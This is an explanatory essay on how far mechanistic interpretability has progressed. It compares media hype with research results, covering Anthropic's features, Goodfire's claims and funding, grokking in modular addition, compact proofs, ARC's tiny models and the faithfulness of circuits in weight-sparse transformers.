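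The press was fairly careful. Axios wrote that Anthropic had mapped portions of the model's "mind", but also reported the researchers' warnings about how incomplete their catalog was and what completing it might cost. Lee called the research a significant breakthrough. In the same article, he described Claude 3 Sonnet as both the mid-sized version of Anthropic's latest frontier model and a "GPT-3.5-class model", which would put it a generation behind GPT-4. The two descriptions are compatible only if "frontier" refers to the Claude 3 family as a whole, a distinction headline writers seldom make when they cover work on interpreting frontier models.

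Golden Gate Claude was the part of this research that most people saw. The demonstration was accurate and easy to understand, but it did not explain how the model normally answers a question. In an information sheet, Anthropic says the demonstration could point toward a future in which users have far more ability to steer AI models. It describes the research as at an early stage and as having significant potential for businesses.

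Casper, who had complained that the study did not show practical usefulness, went further in *EIS XIII* (2024). He wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability agenda was less about practical safety work than about what he called "safety washing", meaning an effort to win credit on social media, in the news and with governments. This suspicion is hard to test because the same experiments could serve both purposes. In the study's limitations section, Templeton and colleagues described how incomplete their set of features was, which counts against the strongest version of his charge.

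### Perfect HD in March 2025

TIME reported that Anthropic's new tool let researchers see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active inside Claude. This is true of the neurons, since a developer can record every number a network computes, which no brain scanner can do for a brain. But it is not true of the features and circuits, which come from a substitute network that reproduced Haiku's activations with an error of more than 20 percent.

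TIME's article also quoted Anthropic's warning that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short prompts. But it described the planned "rabbit" rhyme without mentioning that the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. A reader would probably conclude that Claude always plans its rhymes and that Anthropic can watch it do it.

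### The reception of Goodfire's essay

The gap was widest in October 2026, after Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* as a working hypothesis. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote on social media that it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, suggested that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning.

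In a post quoted by thezvi, Evžen Wybitul reported seeing OpenAI staff from outside interpretability treat the essay almost as a religious event, while interpretability researchers called it fine. Nanda was among those who were unconvinced.

Ball was also more cautious when writing at length in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability is very far from solved, and that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about the discovery but wrong about what it means.

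News articles followed the same pattern as in 2024 and 2025, with bold headlines or quotations above more careful text. Xataka told Spanish readers in the headline of *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* that a scientist believes he is about to solve the problem of understanding AI, but the article explains that Cammarata offers an ambitious hypothesis and no definitive proof. The Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV used an analyst's remark that the importance was hard to overstate in the headline of *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*. Hindustan Times repeated roon's prediction but added that it was too early to tell whether the approach would scale to frontier models.

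Goodfire published its detailed evidence in the companion paper almost four weeks after the essay. By then, the claim about models with trillions of parameters had reached general readers in several countries.

The Chinchilla study is a counterexample. Lieberum and colleagues had the largest circuit analysis at the time, and they openly reported its contradictions and partial failures. Hendrycks and Hiscott could later use the study to criticize the field because of that openness.

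### The market for interpretability

Goodfire has more at stake in this publicity than an academic group would. According to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), the company raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding, from investors including Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

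SVDaily described Goodfire's product, Ember, as giving "direct, programmable access" to a model's internal thoughts. Goodfire's own researchers were much more candid that month, reporting unexpected ways that DeepSeek R1 had responded to steering.

In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese article relaying reporting by The Information, says an OpenAI executive later proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times the February valuation, or forming some other commercial partnership. OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while investigating safety incidents involving its own models, and hoped Goodfire's technology would help it understand them. The two companies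 did not agree on a sale.

Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI's first approaches came before the essay appeared in October, so the essay's reception cannot explain them. The talks should affect how readers interpret that reception, because some of the strongest praise came from employees of OpenAI, which had considered buying Goodfire. There is no evidence that roon or Ball knew about the talks, but the public did not learn of them until a month after the essay.

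IT之家 reports that Goodfire's managers preferred independence because selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run. A company with that plan has a commercial reason to show that its methods work on the largest models available, whoever built them.

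## How the record reads when the standard of understanding is held fixed

Measuring progress by the largest model with an explained behavior leaves open what counts as an explanation. Another approach is to fix the standard first and then look for the largest model that meets it. The strictest standard is a complete account of everything a model does, and the models that come closest to meeting it are tiny.

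### Addition on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, claimed to "fully reverse engineer" how small one-layer transformers learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. They used the equivalent of a clock with 113 numbers.

The networks turn numbers into angles and add the angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps for inputs a and b and a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number:

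1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into the matching sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 when c is right.

A single frequency would not be enough because 113 is prime, so every frequency gives some wrong answers a score of cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, when the right answer scores 1. The networks add up the scores from several frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

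Nanda and colleagues used this account to explain grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly starts to get new sums right. They found that the trigonometric mechanism had grown gradually before the jump, which came when the network removed what it had memorized.

The account doesn't hold for every network that learns the task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), later researchers found some networks that had learned a different algorithm and others that ran several in parallel. The networks are also very small. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) used a one-layer transformer with vectors of 128 numbers for tasks of this kind. A model of that width with one standard layer has roughly 200,000 parameters, about 1/500 as many as GPT-2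 small.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

The word "fully" was the researchers' own judgment. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed a way to measure how good an explanation is. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove how accurate it is with less computation than running it on every input.

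"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs, each trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The dimensions it gives imply 8,320 parameters per model. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

A brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Roughly speaking, if no single smaller number can make the model answer incorrectly, a mixture of them can't either, so the proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume that the missing part has the worst possible effect.

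| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation to avoid checking all combinations of three | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use a cheaper bound on errors in the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Gross and colleagues also compared short proofs that treat the attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to. The guarantees tended to be better for models that fit this description more closely, as they should be if they measure the quality of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy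 and simplicity.

The main obstacle was small approximation errors, which mostly did not build up in the real model. Unless the reason for this is known, a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors add up. In one case, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often stay small for no short, human-readable reason. If so, this standard gets harder to meet as models get deeper, even when every component is easy to name.

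### Where full explanations stop

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, published *AlgZoo*, a set of even smaller test cases. Its networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks. ARC thinks the field has spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very complex ones.

ARC treats an explanation as a way to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC's researchers count the explanation's surprises in bits. A yes-or-no check of the weights counts as one bit, and an unlikely coincidence counts as more. They add any surprise left in the measured accuracy. They consider the network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it.

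The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons. The version for two numbers has 10 parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers divided its possible inputs into six regions and explained the network's output in each. The explanation took about 40 bits, of which 22 came from checking that two pairs of coefficients were almost exactly equal. It predicted the error rate very closely, and ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

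The version for three numbers has 32 parameters and is 98.5 percent accurate. ARC's researchers believe they "more-or-less" fully understand it, though they are less sure. It is the largest model for which they make the claim.

The researchers did not succeed with a network that has 432 parameters and reads ten numbers. They worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent, and others use the largest number with one position left out. They used this principle to build a network by hand that was 99 percent accurate, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained network. But most of the other 11 neurons had denser connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the network they built. They also had no explanation for how the errors in their approximations combine.

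A comparable result in a large language model would count as a good partial explanation. ARC considers this one inadequate because it does not estimate accuracy as well as running the network on random inputs does. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August 2026 talk on such models, Hilton proposed that a practical intermediate goal would be to match random sampling using the same amount of computation. He still called the models "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

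The largest completely understood model has about 200,000 parameters by Nanda and colleagues' standard and 32 by ARC's. ARC cites modular addition as earlier work with the same aim but gives no surprise count for it, so the smaller number reflects a stricter test, not a loss of knowledge. The limit of 32 is approximate, since ARC has not worked much on models between 32 and 432 parameters.

### Transformers trained to be readable

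Another approach is to train models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to follow.

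The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

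One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

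Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They also caused errors in the model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

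Making the weights sparser while keeping the total number of parameters fixed made the models easier to read but worse at predicting code. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They think it would be infeasible to fully interpret frontier models by this method. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

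### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, published by Jacob Drori in February 2026, describes a replication on models trained on short English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as Gao and colleagues had found, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori found four signs that the circuits did not describe what the complete model does.

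The search also found circuits for a meaningless task. Drori asked for a circuit that would continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and about 30 nodes were enough for over 95 percent accuracy. Choosing the right pronoun, which the model really does, took about 10 nodes. In other cases, the circuit lacked an attention pattern that the full model relied on, or a node responded to different things once the rest of the model was removed.

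The clearest evidence came from sentences with two names, where the model should choose the pronoun that matches the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. On those sentences, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the complete model was right 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits followed a rule that worked on the sentences used in the search but that the model could not have been using.

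Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. He thinks averages might have produced circuits that were more faithful but had about 100 nodes, even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. He blames the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. The objection is also weaker against the bracket circuit, because that circuit's predictions held in the complete model. Gao and colleagues had already cautioned that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

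Later researchers avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short program predicting where in a text a given weight matters. They then tested on new text whether keeping the weight only at the predicted places restored most of the performance lost by removing it, and whether keeping it only at the other places failed to do so. On their strictest version of the test, 15 percent of the sampled nonzero weights passed in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 percent in Drori's, compared with 1.5 percent in Drori's ordinary model and 0.4 percent in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Sparse training helps a great deal by this measure, but most nonzero weights still lack a short explanation that passes.

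Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. For each token, their five-layer model of children's stories uses 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer. In 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95 percent of the model's confidence in its answer, and the median circuit size was 12 neurons. They note that such scores are still proxies, because nobody knows the true circuit.

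### Four axes of progress

Model size does not appear among the measures of progress in a widely shared agenda for the field. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose authors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, list four axes:

- how well researchers can divide a network into meaningful parts, and how deeply they can describe what the parts do;
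- how much of the network they have divided or described;
- how wide a range of tasks the analysis covers;
- whether they understand only the finished model or also how its mechanisms form during training.

Size affects the second axis indirectly, because the same number of described components makes up a smaller share of a larger network. Sharkey and colleagues want methods that scale, since most research uses models smaller than those at the frontier, but they treat scale as a condition for useful interpretability, not as a measure of understanding.

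On these axes, the modular-addition work did better than any study of a large language model. It covered a whole network, every input the network can receive and the course of training. The Llama 3.1 405B study describes one behavior in depth, but it covers little of the network and a narrow set of stories. Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes explaining an arbitrary behavior look easier than it is.

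### The largest model for each kind of claim

The table sorts the main results by the five kinds of claim introduced at the start. For the end of each period, it gives the largest model whose size has been published. A question mark indicates a doubtful entry.

| Claim | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming what a component responds to | 13 billion (Anthropic's largest induction-head model) | 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 671 billion (DeepSeek R1) | Trillions? (Kimi K3) |
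| Locating the components that matter | 0.1 billion (GPT-2 small) | 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 405 billion? (Llama 3.1) | No change |
| Describing the algorithm | 0.1 billion (GPT-2 small) | 7 billion (Alpaca); 70 billion? (Chinchilla) | 405 billion (Llama 3.1) | No change |
| Tracing one prompt | None | None | 2 billion (Gemma 2) | 8 billion (Llama 3.1); 35 billion? (Qwen3.6) |
| Predicting the model on new inputs | 0.1 billion (GPT-2 small) | 7 billion? (Alpaca) | 70 billion? (Llama) | No change |

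The entry for Kimi K3 is doubtful because the detailed published evidence concerns a 35-billion-parameter model. The study of Llama 3.1 405B located the relevant layers and token positions, but not individual heads or MLPs. For Chinchilla, the algorithm covers only the last stage of answering a question. In Qwen3.6, researchers traced links between neurons to describe the neurons, which is not quite the same as explaining an answer.

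Including closed models would change the tracing row most. Claude 3.5 Haiku would lead it in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 would lead it in 2026 if the example of the answer 491 is enough. Both entries depend on attribution graphs, which may misrepresent a model's circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known circuit, where the transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced the same behavior. In the Dallas example, the swap from Texas to California is good evidence against this error because it changed an intermediate step in Haiku itself, but most graphs have not been tested this way.

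The record for naming neurons or features has risen most steadily, with a larger model in every period, partly because a label for one neuron or feature can be just as short in a large model as in a small one. The record for explaining algorithms has also risen a long way, but each entry covers a single, narrow task. No model close to the size of GPT-2 small has been completely explained.

The record for prediction has hardly changed. GPT-2 small is still the only entry without a question mark, because Wang and colleagues predicted a kind of mistake from its circuit. The tests of Alpaca on new prompts checked the results of interventions, not the unmodified model's answers, and the tests of the 70-billion-parameter Llama on more varied stories were only preliminary.

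The record may reflect what researchers choose to test as much as what they could achieve. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly as the ability to predict a network's behavior from its mechanisms, yet few studies of large models make such predictions in advance. The Llama study, for instance, used only stories the model had answered correctly. A harder test of the study's algorithm would be predicting which stories the model gets wrong.
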